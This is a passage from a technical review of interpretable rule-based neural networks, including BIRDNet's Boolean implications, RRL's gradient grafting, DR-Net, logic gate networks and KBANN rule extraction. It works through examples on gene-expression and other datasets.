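Frequent-itemset mining, often used to analyze shopping baskets, is a more general method. It finds sets of items that often occur together and turns them into rules such as "baskets with milk also contain bread". This rule's confidence is the share of baskets with milk that also contain bread, and the user sets the minimum confidence for accepting a rule. The rules can combine any number of items, while BIRDNet's always have two features. But high confidence doesn't show that the items are related. If 96% of all baskets contain bread, then "if milk, then bread" has a confidence of about 96% even if the two are unrelated. BIRDNet's second test would reject that rule.

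The following cases, calculated from the published criteria, show how far the methods can disagree about "if a is high, then b is high".

| Samples | a high | b low | Exceptions | BIRDNet | Sahoo and colleagues | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 453 | 5% | 50% | 0 | fails | passes | 100% |
| 453 | 50% | 50% | 22 | passes | passes | 90% |
| 6,000 | 8% | 90% | 300 | passes | fails | 37.5% |

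The third case is the most troubling. The rule "if a is high, then b is high" applies to 480 samples, but b is low in 300 of them. Few readers would guess from the rule that it usually fails. It passes BIRDNet's tests because the 300 exceptions are only 5% of all 6,000 samples, and because unrelated features would have produced 432. The rule does contain some information, since b is high in 37.5% of the samples where a is high and in only 10% overall. Sahoo and colleagues' error rate for this case is 0.34, far above their limit.

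Whether BIRDNet's networks contain such rules depends on the data and on how many stronger implications there are to fill the available units. On TCGA RPPA, a set of protein measurements from 7,500 tumours, the two rule layers together had about 7,100 units out of a possible 10,000, so at least one layer must have kept every implication that passed.

### From implications to connections

After removing duplicates, BIRDNet keeps up to 5,000 implications with the smallest p and creates one hidden unit for each. The layer computes

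(W ⊙ M)x + b,

where x is the list of inputs, W the table of weights, M the mask, and b the list of biases. The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by the entry of the mask in the same position. Every row of the mask belongs to one unit and has a 1 for each of its two features and a 0 everywhere else.

A feature that appears in none of the retained implications has no connection to the network, so BIRDNet cannot use it, however well it predicts the class.

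Ranking by p also favours implications between features that are almost interchangeable, which an ordinary correlation would also find. In Dash's METABRIC breast cancer training set of 1,579 samples, a perfect implication has a p of about 10⁻¹⁹⁷ if a is high in half the samples and b is low in half. If a is high in only 5%, p is about 10⁻¹⁷. In the first case, the two features must be high in exactly the same samples. When more than 5,000 implications pass, the one-way relations that made the method attractive to biologists are therefore the most likely to drop out.

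#### Starting weights

The type of an implication sets the signs of its unit's two starting weights. A feature gets a positive weight if it is high in the rule and a negative weight if it is low. For example, the unit for "if a is high, then b is low" starts with a positive weight on a and a negative weight on b. A unit for two equivalent features starts with two positive weights, and a unit for two opposite features starts with one positive and one negative weight.

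The rule "if XIST is high, then RPS4Y1 is low" shows what such a unit responds to. In Sahoo and colleagues' data, all but six of the 531 breast samples had a high XIST and a low RPS4Y1, and all the prostate samples had the reverse, so the rule is true of both groups. A unit with a positive weight on XIST and a negative weight on RPS4Y1 gives a large total for the breast samples and a negative total for the prostate samples, which a ReLU turns into 0. The unit therefore starts out detecting high XIST with low RPS4Y1, which is one of the combinations the rule allows.

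The same rule can also be written as "if RPS4Y1 is high, then XIST is low". A unit built from this version would start with the opposite signs and respond to the prostate samples instead. Although the two versions are logically equivalent, a unit's starting behaviour depends on which one BIRDNet happened to keep. Training can later reverse the signs.

Batch normalisation, a ReLU and dropout follow each rule layer, in that order. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's output using its mean and spread over a group of examples, then applies a learned scale and shift. Dropout sets randomly chosen outputs to zero during training so that the network does not rely on a few units.

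### The second layer

Each unit in the second layer represents an implication between units in the first. To find these implications, BIRDNet runs the training data through the first layer and treats the outputs as a new table, with one column per unit. It then repeats the procedure on this table, from StepMiner to the ranking by p. Dash limits the networks to two rule layers, and construction stops earlier if a layer would have fewer than 10 implications.

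A second-layer rule has the form "if the unit for a and b is high, then the unit for c and d is high", so it can involve up to four features. In these rules, "high" means above a threshold that StepMiner sets for the second round of mining, whereas Dash calls a unit active when its output is above zero. If a unit's rescaled total follows a bell curve around zero, its output is positive for half the samples, but StepMiner would mark only about a quarter of all samples as high. The unit would be active but low for about another quarter.

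A more serious weakness is that Dash's procedure builds both layers before any training. The second round of mining therefore uses the outputs that the first layer produces with its starting weights. Training then changes those weights, and BIRDNet does not repeat the search. An implication between two first-layer units that held for 95% of the samples when BIRDNet created the second-layer unit may no longer hold after training. The first layer's implications are safer because they relate measurements that training does not change.

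The binomial test is also less informative here than it was for the original features. With 2,000 features and 5,000 first-layer units, each feature feeds five units on average, so at least 20,000 pairs of units must share a feature. The outputs of such a pair will often be related simply because both units use the same measurement, so a tiny p-value may reflect the wiring of the first layer rather than a regularity in the biology. These pairs could fill the second layer, which holds only 5,000 implications.

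### Counting the parameters

A dense layer with d inputs and h units has hd weights. BIRDNet allows at most two nonzero weights per unit, or 2h in total, so the share of nonzero weights is at most 2h/(hd) = 2/d. This limit is 0.1% with 2,000 inputs and 0.04% in a second layer that takes its inputs from 5,000 units.

The classifier head, which has no mask, follows the last rule layer and turns the rule units' outputs into class scores. Dash compares BIRDNet with a dense network that has the same layers and head but no masks. The count below is for 2,000 features and two layers of 5,000 units.

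| | BIRDNet | Dense twin |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into the first rule layer | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Weights into the second rule layer | 10,000 | 25,000,000 |
| Biases of the rule units | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Everything else, mainly the head | about 340,500 | about 340,500 |
| Total | about 370,500 | about 35.4 million |

BIRDNet thus has about 95 times fewer active parameters than its twin. The reduction is smaller for tables with fewer features, at about 32 times on TCGA RPPA (258 features) and about 3 times on a set of mouse protein measurements (77 features).

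The rule layers account for only 30,000 of BIRDNet's 370,500 parameters, and Dash's table lists the remaining 92% under the dense head. Connecting 5,000 rule units directly to six classes would take only about 30,000 weights, so the head must contain a hidden layer of its own. A layer of 64 units would have 320,000 incoming weights. Adding the rule layers' 30,000 parameters and two batch-normalisation parameters for each of the 10,000 rule units gives 370,000, almost exactly Dash's total.

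A small dense network connects the named rules to the class scores. Its units have no names, and each mixes the outputs of up to 5,000 rule units. The mask guarantees that every rule unit is wired as claimed, but the path from the rules to the prediction is still as hard to read as in any other dense network.

The ratio of 95 also depends on the choice of twin. The dense twin has 35 million parameters because it copies the width of BIRDNet's layers, which need to be wide because each unit holds only one rule. A designer starting from scratch would be unlikely to use that many parameters to learn from 453 samples. Logistic regression, which Dash includes among his comparisons, has no hidden layers and gives each class one weight per feature. For 2,000 features and six classes, it needs about 12,000 parameters, about a thirtieth as many as BIRDNet.

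### What the data must provide

BIRDNet suits data whose features divide naturally into high and low. Gene activity often does, because many genes are switched on in some tissues and off in others. But a quantity such as body height spreads evenly around its mean, so rules about it would depend on an arbitrary cutoff.

The table also needs many features. With 77 columns, there are only 2,926 pairs to search, and the masks save few weights. With ten columns, a dense layer has only five times as many weights as a BIRDNet layer of the same width, and the head would add more weights than the masks save.

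The number of samples needed depends on the features. A perfect implication between two evenly divided features can pass with 49 samples, but the rule with a high value in only 5% of cases needs 546. *Machine learning identifies signatures of macrophage reactivity and tolerance* gives 200 samples as the usual size above which Boolean implications are strong and robust, although its own network came from 197. Dash suggests using existing knowledge to shape the network when samples are scarce, but BIRDNet has no way to include it. KBANN's advantage over a dense network was largest when samples were scarce, because its rules added information that the few examples did not contain, which implications mined from those same examples cannot do.

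Finally, the relevant relationships must show up in pairs of features. Some rules with three features meet this condition. As Sahoo and colleagues point out, "c is high only when a is high and b is low" breaks down into "if a is low, then c is low" and "if b is high, then c is low". But suppose a and b are unrelated, each is high in half the samples, and c is high when exactly one of them is high. Any two of the three features then look unrelated, so BIRDNet finds no implication among them, although any two always determine the third. Searching for such rules directly would mean examining about 1.3 billion triples of 2,000 features, each with eight combinations of high and low. At a cut-off of 10⁻⁶, more than 10,000 of these 10.7 billion tests could succeed by chance, twice the number of rules a BIRDNet layer can hold.

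## Learning the rules during training

BIRDNet fixes which features each unit uses before training, but other networks start without rules. Their units can initially use every input, and training adjusts weights that set how strongly each input belongs to a unit's rule. This is difficult because gradient descent changes weights in small steps, while a condition is either part of a rule or not.

### Soft AND and soft OR

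The Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), which appeared earlier in the tic-tac-toe comparison, has layers of AND units and OR units followed by a weighted sum for each class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification*, give every input a truth value h and every connection a weight w, both between 0 and 1. Each unit applies one of two formulas, which they took from Payani and Fekri:

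AND = (1 − w₁(1 − h₁)) × (1 − w₂(1 − h₂)) × … × (1 − wₙ(1 − hₙ))

OR = 1 − (1 − h₁w₁) × (1 − h₂w₂) × … × (1 − hₙwₙ)

A weight of 0 makes an input's factor equal to 1, so the input has no effect. If all weights and truth values are exactly 0 or 1, the formulas give ordinary AND and OR.

Suppose a unit has weights of 0.9 on fever, 0.8 on cough and 0.1 on rash. Rounding these weights leaves a rule about fever and cough only. The table compares the soft formulas with that rule for three patients.

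| Fever | Cough | Rash | Soft AND | Fever AND cough | Soft OR | Fever OR cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

These formulas cannot negate an input. For a rule containing "NOT fever", RRL needs a second input that is true when fever is false, which doubles the number of weights. In Neural Logic Networks, Perreault and colleagues instead let weights range from −1 to 1. A negative weight means the rule requires the input to be false, and the input's factor in the AND formula becomes 1 − |w|h. They also multiply the result of an AND unit by a bias between 0 and 1, which stands for conditions the data do not record. For example, if the data show that an object is a ball but not its colour, and 30% of balls are green, a unit for "green ball" can have the single condition "ball" and a bias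 of 0.3.

Both designs also learn how to binarise numerical features. For each feature, RRL draws 5, 10 or 50 random lower bounds and the same number of upper bounds, and training selects among them through the weights. An AND unit that selects one lower and one upper bound describes an interval, such as an account balance between 1,757 and 7,017. The bounds never move, so a good rule depends on a suitable bound having been drawn. Neural Logic Networks use a sigmoid for each boundary, and training adjusts its position and steepness.

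### Why training stalls

Gradient descent changes a weight according to how steeply the output responds to it. For the soft AND, this slope is (h − 1) times the product of all the other inputs' factors. With 200 inputs and a factor of 0.95 for each, the product is 0.95¹⁹⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the weight barely changes. The product can be much smaller in an untrained unit. If every weight is 0.5 and half of the 200 inputs are false, it is about 10⁻³⁰.

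This problem is called vanishing gradients, and RRL's random bounds make it worse by multiplying the number of inputs. One dataset that Wang and colleagues used has 561 measurements from smartphone sensors. With ten lower and ten upper bounds for each measurement, every first-layer unit would have 11,220 inputs. Training with the original formulas failed on this dataset but worked on small ones. It also worked on a Facebook-page dataset with 4,714 true-or-false features, because fewer than 30 of them are true in any example. In an OR unit, only the true inputs have factors other than 1, so the product stays well above zero.

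#### A slower function

Wang and colleagues' first remedy is to pass the product, v, through another function:

1 / (1 − ln v).

This function equals 1 when v is 1 and approaches 0 much more slowly than v does. For 200 factors of 0.95, v is 0.000035 and the function returns 0.089. The slope for a false input is then about 0.008, more than 200 times as large as before. However, the soft AND becomes less accurate. Because the logarithm of 0 is infinite, the method adds a tiny constant, such as 10⁻¹⁰, to each factor. An AND unit with one definitely false condition then outputs about 0.04 instead of 0.

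In *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification* (2023), Wang, Zhang and colleagues later replaced these formulas with ones that can be computed as a matrix multiplication. The original formulas need an intermediate result for every combination of example, input and unit. A single layer with 10,000 inputs and 1,000 units therefore needs 320 million intermediate results to process 32 examples at a time.

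#### Restarting dead rules

Perreault and colleagues keep the plain products and restart units that have stopped learning. A rule is dead if its bias, or every weight that carries its output to the next layer, has fallen to 0. Such a rule has no effect on the predictions, and its conditions receive no gradient. After each pass through the training data, the method gives every dead rule new random weights and a bias of 1, but sets its outgoing weights to 0 so that the restart does not change any prediction. An outgoing weight can then grow if the new rule switches on for examples that the other rules miss.

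With 128 rule units, training can start from many random points and keep the promising ones. One penalty discourages empty rules by applying when the sizes of a unit's weights add up to less than 1. Another grows with every weight, which favours short rules. Restarting gives a rule another chance to be learned but does not make the gradients larger, and Perreault and colleagues still list vanishing gradients among the method's severe limitations.

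### Closing the discretisation gap

A soft network that fits the data well can turn into a poor set of rules when its weights are rounded. Suppose an AND unit has a weight of 0.4 on each of ten conditions, all of them false. The soft AND outputs 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006. Rounding the weights at a threshold of 0.5 removes all ten conditions, and an AND without conditions is always true, so the output jumps to 1. This difference between the continuous network and its rules is called the discretisation gap.

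An earlier design from the same group, Concept Rule Sets, rounds the weights at 0.5 after training. It also rounds randomly chosen weights during training to keep the rounded network close to the unrounded one. Wang and colleagues report that this fails in large networks, where the extracted rules can behave so differently from the network that they are useless in most cases.

#### Why the usual estimator fails in RRL

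One alternative is to train the rounded network itself. Rounding has no useful slope, so researchers often use a *straight-through estimator*. The network computes its output with rounded values, but training treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1 when working backwards from the error.

The product formulas also cause trouble for the straight-through estimator in RRL. With rounded weights, every factor is either 0 or 1, and the slope for a weight is nonzero only if changing that weight alone would change the unit's output. For example, if a patient has none of the three symptoms in the rule "fever AND cough AND rash", dropping any one condition leaves the output at 0, so all the slopes are 0. In a network with random starting weights, nearly every AND unit contains several false conditions, so almost all the slopes are 0. When Wang and colleagues trained RRL with a straight-through estimator,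 it did not converge.

#### Gradient grafting

Wang and colleagues' solution, gradient grafting, runs the soft and the rounded network side by side. It measures the error on the rounded network's output but uses the soft network to find out how each weight affects the output:

change in weight = −η × (slope of the error at the rounded output) × (slope of the soft output with respect to the weight),

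where η is the learning rate.

For example, an AND unit trained with squared error might have weights of 0.9 on fever and 0.6 on cough. The training example is a patient with a fever but no cough, for whom the correct output is 1. Both weights round to 1, so the rounded unit computes "fever AND cough" and outputs 0. The slope of the error (0 − 1)² with respect to the output is −2, and the slope of the soft unit's output with respect to the weight on cough is −1. With η = 0.1, the weight changes by −0.1 × (−2) × (−1) = −0.2, from 0.6 to 0.4. It now rounds to 0, so the rule becomes "fever" and the rounded unit correctly outputs 1. Its error is now zero, so this example causes no further change, although the soft unit still outputs only 0.6.

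The product of the two slopes is not the true gradient of either network's error. It points in a useful direction only if the soft and rounded outputs respond similarly to the weights. In experiments on three datasets, grafting reduced the training loss faster and more steadily than three other methods for training discrete networks. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence, rather than proof, of convergence.

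The soft and rounded networks differ more as layers are added. Each soft layer's output differs somewhat from that of its rounded counterpart, and the next soft layer adds its own difference to the inexact values it receives. In the 2023 version, Wang and colleagues therefore feed each soft layer the rounded outputs of the previous layer and graft the gradients layer by layer, so that the differences no longer accumulate.

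After training, RRL discards the soft layers and predicts only with the rounded ones. The rules read from its logical layers are therefore the ones it uses to predict, but the weights in the final sum remain continuous.

#### Rounding one weight at a time

Perreault and colleagues train the soft network first and then round its weights with a greedy algorithm. In their example, an AND unit has weights of 0.80 on "ball", −0.65 on "green" and 0.15 on "heavy". Read as probabilities, these weights mean the object is probably a ball, probably not green and possibly heavy, which is hard to interpret as a single rule. Rounding them to 1, −1 and 0 gives the rule "a ball that is not green".

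| Object | Soft AND | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| heavy ball, not green | 1.00 | 1 |
| light ball, not green | 0.85 | 1 |
| heavy green ball | 0.35 | 0 |
| light green ball | 0.30 | 0 |
| heavy object that is neither a ball nor green | 0.20 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.5 would produce the same rule here, but the greedy algorithm chooses each weight's value by its effect on the error. It starts with the last layer and goes through the weights in order of size. For each one, it compares the error on all the training data when the weight is 0 and when it is 1 or −1, and keeps the value with the lower error before moving to the next. In the earlier example with ten weights of 0.4, it could keep one condition and drop the others if that fitted the data best, whereas the threshold would drop all ten.

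The order matters because each decision depends on the ones before it, and the algorithm never revises earlier ones. The algorithm is also slow, because the number of evaluations grows with the number of weights times the number of examples. For census data on 32,561 people and a network with about 47,000 parameters, it can take more than a billion evaluations.

After rounding, the method briefly retrains the biases and the boundaries of numerical features and removes every weight whose absence does not increase the error. It then resets each rule's bias to the share of the rule's covered examples that belong to its class. For instance, a rule that predicts a disease and covers 50 patients, 45 of whom have it, gets a bias of 0.9.

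When inputs are true or false and the biases have no effect, the rounded formulas are exactly AND and OR. With numerical features, a value close to a boundary still counts as partly true, which can lead to redundant rules. On a dataset of 400 patients, some with chronic kidney disease, Perreault and colleagues combined five trained networks into one that kept 11 rules, although four of those rules were enough to classify every patient correctly. The extra rules reduced the error by moving outputs such as 0.9 closer to 1.

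### Units that do not multiply

Two other designs avoid products altogether, which allows them to use a straight-through estimator. DR-Net, short for Decision Rules Network, has one layer of AND units and a single OR unit, so its output is a DNF. In Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, each AND unit computes

total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

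and outputs 1 only if the total is exactly 1. Every x is 0 or 1. A positive weight requires its input to be true, and a negative weight requires it to be false. Each violated condition lowers the total by the size of its weight. With weights of 0.80 on "ball" and −0.65 on "green", a ball that is not green scores 0.80 − 0.80 + 1 = 1 and switches the unit on. A green ball scores 0.35 and does not.

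The sizes of the weights do not affect the output, so these units follow an exact rule throughout training even though their weights are continuous. But this also means that a small weight counts as much as a large one. If the unit also has a weight of 0.15 on "heavy", a light ball that is not green scores 0.85 and fails. Perreault and colleagues' method turns these weights into "a ball that is not green", but in DR-Net they mean "a heavy ball that is not green".

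DR-Net thus needs weights of exactly zero. To get them, Qiao and colleagues multiply each weight in the AND layer by a switch that is either 0 or 1, and train the probability that the switch is 1. A penalty on these probabilities counts the rules plus all their conditions, so training can balance accuracy against the length of the rule set.

The sum is also why the straight-through estimator works better here than in RRL. The effect of one violated condition on the total does not depend on whether the others hold, so a unit with two violated conditions can receive a signal about both. But DR-Net blocks this signal when the weights of the violated conditions add up to more than 1, which makes the total negative, so training relies on examples that nearly satisfy the rule.

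Each weight in the OR unit is either 0 or 1, which excludes or includes a whole rule. Qiao and colleagues found it more effective to train the two layers alternately. They train the rules for 1,000 passes through the data with the OR weights fixed, then train the OR weights with the rules fixed. This second phase can remove redundant rules and restore useful ones that an earlier phase excluded.

#### Letting each unit choose between AND and OR

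In DR-Net, one layer computes AND and another computes OR, and these roles are fixed before training. The Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators (RNS), described in *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (Wei and Zhu, 2024), also learns which operator each unit computes. Each unit has an extra weight that makes it an AND unit if positive and an OR unit otherwise. The signs of other weights determine which inputs the unit uses and whether it negates them.

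RNS represents true as 1 and false as −1. An AND unit outputs the smallest of its inputs, and an OR unit outputs the largest. If several inputs share the smallest value, training divides the gradient equally among them. For an AND unit with one true and two false inputs, each false input receives half. With the product formula and values of 0 and 1, all three would receive zero. With 100 false inputs, each would still receive a hundredth, far more than 10⁻³⁰. This division is a convention that keeps training going even though correcting only one of several false inputs would not change the unit's output.

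RNS has two logical layers and connects AND units in one only to OR units in the other. This loses little expressive power, because an AND of ANDs is a longer AND. If each layer has 64 units and half of them are AND units, the restriction cuts the number of possible connections from 4,096 to 2,048.

Wei and Zhu illustrate the result with a loan application. One unit represents "(credit score below 600 AND income below $30,000) OR debt ratio above 0.5", which points to rejection. Another represents "(credit score of at least 700 OR income of at least $60,000) AND debt ratio of at most 0.5", which points to approval. For an applicant with a credit score of 720, an income of $65,000 and a debt ratio of 0.22, the first rule is false and the second is true. The rules' weights for approval are 0.3 and 0.7, so the approval score is −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4. The false rule subtracts its weight, whereas in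 RRL it would contribute nothing.

### Normal form, depth and the length of rules

The first rule in the loan example is a DNF. The second is in *conjunctive normal form*, or CNF, which is a set of OR clauses joined by AND. Any true-or-false function has both forms, but one can be much longer than the other. Consider "(fever OR chills) AND (cough OR sore throat)". This CNF has four literals. The equivalent DNF lists every way of choosing one symptom from each pair:

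- fever AND cough
- fever AND sore throat
- chills AND cough
- chills AND sore throat

According to Wang and colleagues, a formula made of n OR pairs joined by AND has 2n literals as a CNF, but as a DNF it has 2ⁿ rules with n literals each, or n × 2ⁿ literals in total. For ten pairs, the CNF has 20 literals and the DNF has 10,240. DR-Net would need 1,024 AND units to represent that DNF, and Qiao and colleagues gave it only 50. CNF has the same disadvantage with ten AND pairs joined by OR, which take 20 literals as a DNF and 10,240 as a CNF.

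RRL puts AND units and OR units in every layer, so it isn't limited to one form. Two layers are enough for both forms, and more layers can express rules that would be long in either. But each added layer gives a reader another set of inputs to replace with their own rules before reaching named features. Perreault and colleagues chose a DNF with two main layers for this reason, and because depth makes vanishing gradients worse. They also prohibit negation in the second layer so that a reader can treat every hidden unit as an AND rule. Negating an AND rule would turn it into an OR rule, because "NOT (a AND b)" is the same as "(NOT a) OR (NOT b)".

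Grouping the values of categorical features before the AND layer makes the restriction to DNF less limiting. A single rule can then cover "occupation is one of these four AND region is one of those four". A plain DNF would need 16 rules, one for each combination.

Some relationships that people can state in a sentence are long in every logical form. One dataset used with Neural Logic Networks describes a balance scale, which tips to the side where weight times distance is larger. The weight and distance on each side can each take five values, giving 625 combinations. The networks can only represent the principle by listing the cases, because AND and OR cannot multiply or compare numbers.

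The designs also differ in how many rules they learn from the same data and how long those rules are. On the census data, Perreault and colleagues' network had on average 69 rules with 22.5 conditions each, while RRL had 2,855 rules with 4.0 conditions each. Judging by Qiao and colleagues' figures, DR-Net had about six rules with 13.5 conditions each. These numbers can't be used to rank the networks, which also differ in accuracy and in how they encode features. Average rule length can be misleading on its own, because each of RRL's rules is easy to read but the prediction is a weighted sum over thousands of them.

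### Logic gate networks

In a *differentiable logic gate network*, every unit receives two inputs and computes one of the 16 possible true-or-false functions of them. These include AND, OR, implication and XOR ("a or b, but not both"). Six of the 16 ignore at least one input, for example "always true" and "NOT a". *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks* (Yue and Jha, 2024) describes an earlier design that connects each unit to two randomly chosen units of the previous layer. In that design, training selects the functions but cannot change the connections.

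Each function has a soft version for values between 0 and 1. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, XOR becomes a + b − 2ab, and "if a, then b" becomes 1 − a + ab. During training, a gate outputs a weighted average of all 16 functions, with positive weights that add up to 1. After training, it keeps only the function with the largest weight.

This step can open another discretisation gap. Suppose a gate gives a weight of 0.4 to AND and 0.3 each to OR and XOR.

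| a | b | AND | OR | XOR | Weighted average | After choosing AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

AND has the largest weight, but when exactly one input is true, the combined weight of OR and XOR exceeds it. The gap closes only if one function comes to dominate. Yue and Jha say that most parts of their networks converge in this way, that the loss from discretising is typically small compared with the ordinary loss on new data, and that discretising sometimes reduces overfitting.

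Their own design also learns the connections. Each of a gate's two inputs starts as a weighted average of all the units in the previous layer, and training gradually shifts the weight towards one of them. Learning functions and connections together would mean searching two sets of options at once, so the method alternates between training the functions and training the connections, keeping the other fixed each time. The first layer learns thresholds for numerical features, and the last layer counts how many of the gates connected to each class are on.

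After discretisation, the wiring claim and the computation claim both hold exactly for every gate, so one can read off its two inputs and its truth table. But a gate's inputs are usually other gates, and the number of features it depends on can double with each layer. A gate in the sixth layer may depend on 64 features, which have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of true and false. Its label may be "a AND b", but a and b have no names that a specialist would recognise.

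Writing out the gate's function in terms of the original features does not necessarily make it easier to understand. A chain of nine XOR gates determines whether an odd number of ten inputs are true, and its DNF needs 512 rules with ten literals each. Somebody who recognises the pattern can replace these rules with a short sentence, but a trained network mixes different functions and may not contain any such pattern. One gate can also feed many others, so a written formula has to repeat the same parts.

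A circuit can therefore be exact and still be hard to understand. Yue and Jha's networks need up to a thousand times fewer basic logic operations than ordinary neural networks, which is useful for small devices. Yue and Jha also report that their best networks generally have few gates, and they simplify the circuits after training. The networks' readability depends on this small size and on having few gates between the named features and the final count.

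## Reading rules and predictions off the trained network

A reader of a trained network may want to know which rules matter for a class, or which rules led to a particular prediction. KBANN and BIRDNet still have continuous weights after training, so answering either question takes extra steps.

### From KBANN's weights to N-of-M rules

Towell and Shavlik treat each trained KBANN unit as a true-or-false rule and look for the inputs that switch it on. They assume that trained units output values near 0 or 1 and that training has not changed what the units stand for. The most direct method searches for every set of incoming links whose weights add up to more than the unit's bias. But the number of sets doubles with each extra link, so any practical search has to stop early. For the promoter problem, a limited search still produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions.

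Such lists tend to be repetitive, often in a regular way. For example, four AND rules that each require a different three of the conditions B, C, D and NOT E are equivalent to the single rule "3 of {B, C, D, NOT E}". Towell and Shavlik's N-of-M method, whose name swaps the letters of the M-of-N rules described earlier, searches for rules of this form directly. The number of AND rules that one such rule can replace grows quickly with the number of conditions, and a "5 of 10" rule replaces 252.

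Their published example is a unit Z with seven incoming links and a bias of 10.9. The links from A, C and F have weights of about 6, and the other four have weights of about 1. The method works as follows:

1. It groups links with similar weights and gives every link in a group the group's average weight. Here A, C and F get 6.1, and the other four get 1.1.
2. It removes groups that cannot affect whether the unit switches on. The four light links contribute at most 4.4. Together with one heavy link they reach 10.5, which is still below the bias, while two heavy links reach 12.2 on their own. The light links therefore never make a difference.
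3. It freezes the remaining weights and retrains the biases, using a steeper sigmoid so that the units behave more like steps. In this example the bias stays at 10.9.
4. It writes the unit as a rule. Z is true if 6.1 times the number of true inputs among A, C and F exceeds 10.9, which simplifies to "2 of {A, C, F}".

In real networks, this arithmetic is not always enough to complete the second step, so the method also sets each group's input to zero in turn for each training example. It keeps only the groups whose removal switches the unit on or off for at least one example.

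If two groups remain, the last step can produce several rules. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that needs a total above 10.0 and receives 5.1 for each true condition among B, C, D and E, and 3.5 for each among X, Y and Z. The total is high enough if two conditions from the first group are true, or one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. When a unit would need more than five such rules, the method leaves it as a weighted sum with a threshold.

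Of the eight rules extracted for the two sites where the enzyme touches a promoter, four stayed in this weighted form. Towell and Shavlik call the result "somewhat murky", but much easier to understand than the network's 3,000 links. The extracted rules are also informative to biologists. The original rules required every letter to match, but the extracted ones allow some mismatches and identify positions where a particular wrong letter rules out a match. The rules about the conformation of the DNA disappeared. Another program, which revises rules without a neural network, also dropped them, so their removal probably reflects the data and not the extraction method.

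A reader can explain one prediction by checking which extracted rules hold for the DNA sequence, working from the inputs upwards.

#### Accuracy and agreement with the network

On test examples, the extracted rules were as accurate as the networks they came from or slightly more accurate. In Towell and Shavlik's earliest tests, the rules were significantly more accurate on both DNA problems. They attribute this to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples. Grouping the weights and removing the light ones may discard such details. In support of this, the gap between training and test accuracy was smaller for the rules than for the networks. When Towell and Shavlik changed the training method to reduce overfitting, the networks improved while the rules stayed about the same, and the differences were no longer significant.

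Extracted rules can be as accurate as the network yet classify individual examples differently. Towell and Shavlik report that, on the training examples, the rules gave the same answer as the network 93% of the time for splice junctions and 99% for promoters. When the network was wrong, the rules matched its answer only 31% and 10% of the time, respectively. The 10% figure must come from very few cases, because 99% overall agreement leaves room for hardly any errors. Still, the rules usually cannot explain why the network misclassified a sequence, because they classify it differently.

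Towell and Shavlik's results show that KBANN's knowledge can be extracted after training, at least from networks that start from an expert's rules. This contradicts Perreault and colleagues, who write that nobody could do so because the network's representation was distributed. Towell and Shavlik say their extraction method does not work on networks with random starting weights, because the units in those networks violate its assumptions.

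### Finding the rules for a class in BIRDNet

BIRDNet's units have names before training starts, so reading the network for a class means finding out which units are associated with it. Dash does this with a fifth of the samples, held back from training. A unit counts as active on a sample if its output after the ReLU is above zero. For each unit and class, Dash calculates four figures:

- *Precision* is the share of the samples activating the unit that belong to the class.
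- *Recall* is the share of the class's samples that activate the unit.
- *Lift* is the precision divided by the class's share of all samples. A lift of 1 means that the unit's activity carries no information about the class.
- *Support* is the amount of data behind these figures, usually counted as the number of samples that activate the unit.

A fifth of the METABRIC breast cancer samples is about 395, of which about 44 belong to the HER2 subtype. If a unit is active on 60 samples and 33 of these are HER2, its precision is 33/60 = 0.55, its recall is 33/44 = 0.75, its lift is 0.55 divided by 44/395, or 4.9, and its support is 60. Dash reports this precision and lift for the unit named "if STARD3 is high, then GRB7 is high", but the count of 60 is invented for the example.

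The table shows the most precise unit for each of eight classes. The first four are breast cancer subtypes in METABRIC, and the others are cancer types in TCGA RNA-seq, which covers 26 types. Dividing precision by lift gives the share of samples in each class.

| Class | Rule the unit is named after | Precision | Lift | Class's share | Biological support cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HER2 | STARD3 high → GRB7 high | 0.55 | 4.9 | 11% | yes |
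| Basal | ROPN1B high → ROPN1 high | 0.64 | 6.1 | 10% | yes |
| Luminal A | UBE2C low → AURKA low | 0.73 | 2.1 | 35% | yes |
| Claudin-low | IL23A high → CCL5 high | 0.56 | 5.0 | 11% | yes |
| Low-grade glioma (brain) | HEPN1 high → HEPACAM high | 0.49 | 9.4 | 5% | no |
| Colon | CEACAM5 high → FXYD3 high | 0.25 | 7.7 | 3% | no |
| Invasive breast | SPDEF high → TMC5 high | 0.46 | 3.8 | 12% | no |
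| Cervical | KRT6A high → KRT15 high | 0.17 | 5.6 | 3% | no |

Dash ranks units by precision because specialists find it intuitive, and also reports lift because precision tends to be higher for common classes. The luminal A unit has the highest precision in the table but the lowest lift, since more than a third of all samples are luminal A. By contrast, samples that activate the cervical unit are 5.6 times as likely as samples overall to have cervical cancer, but 83% of them have some other cancer.

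These figures describe the unit's activity, not the truth of the implication. An implication that holds for at least 95% of samples cannot have a lift above 1/0.95, or about 1.05, for any class, so the STARD3 unit must be active under a narrower condition than the implication it is named for.

#### Which rules have independent support

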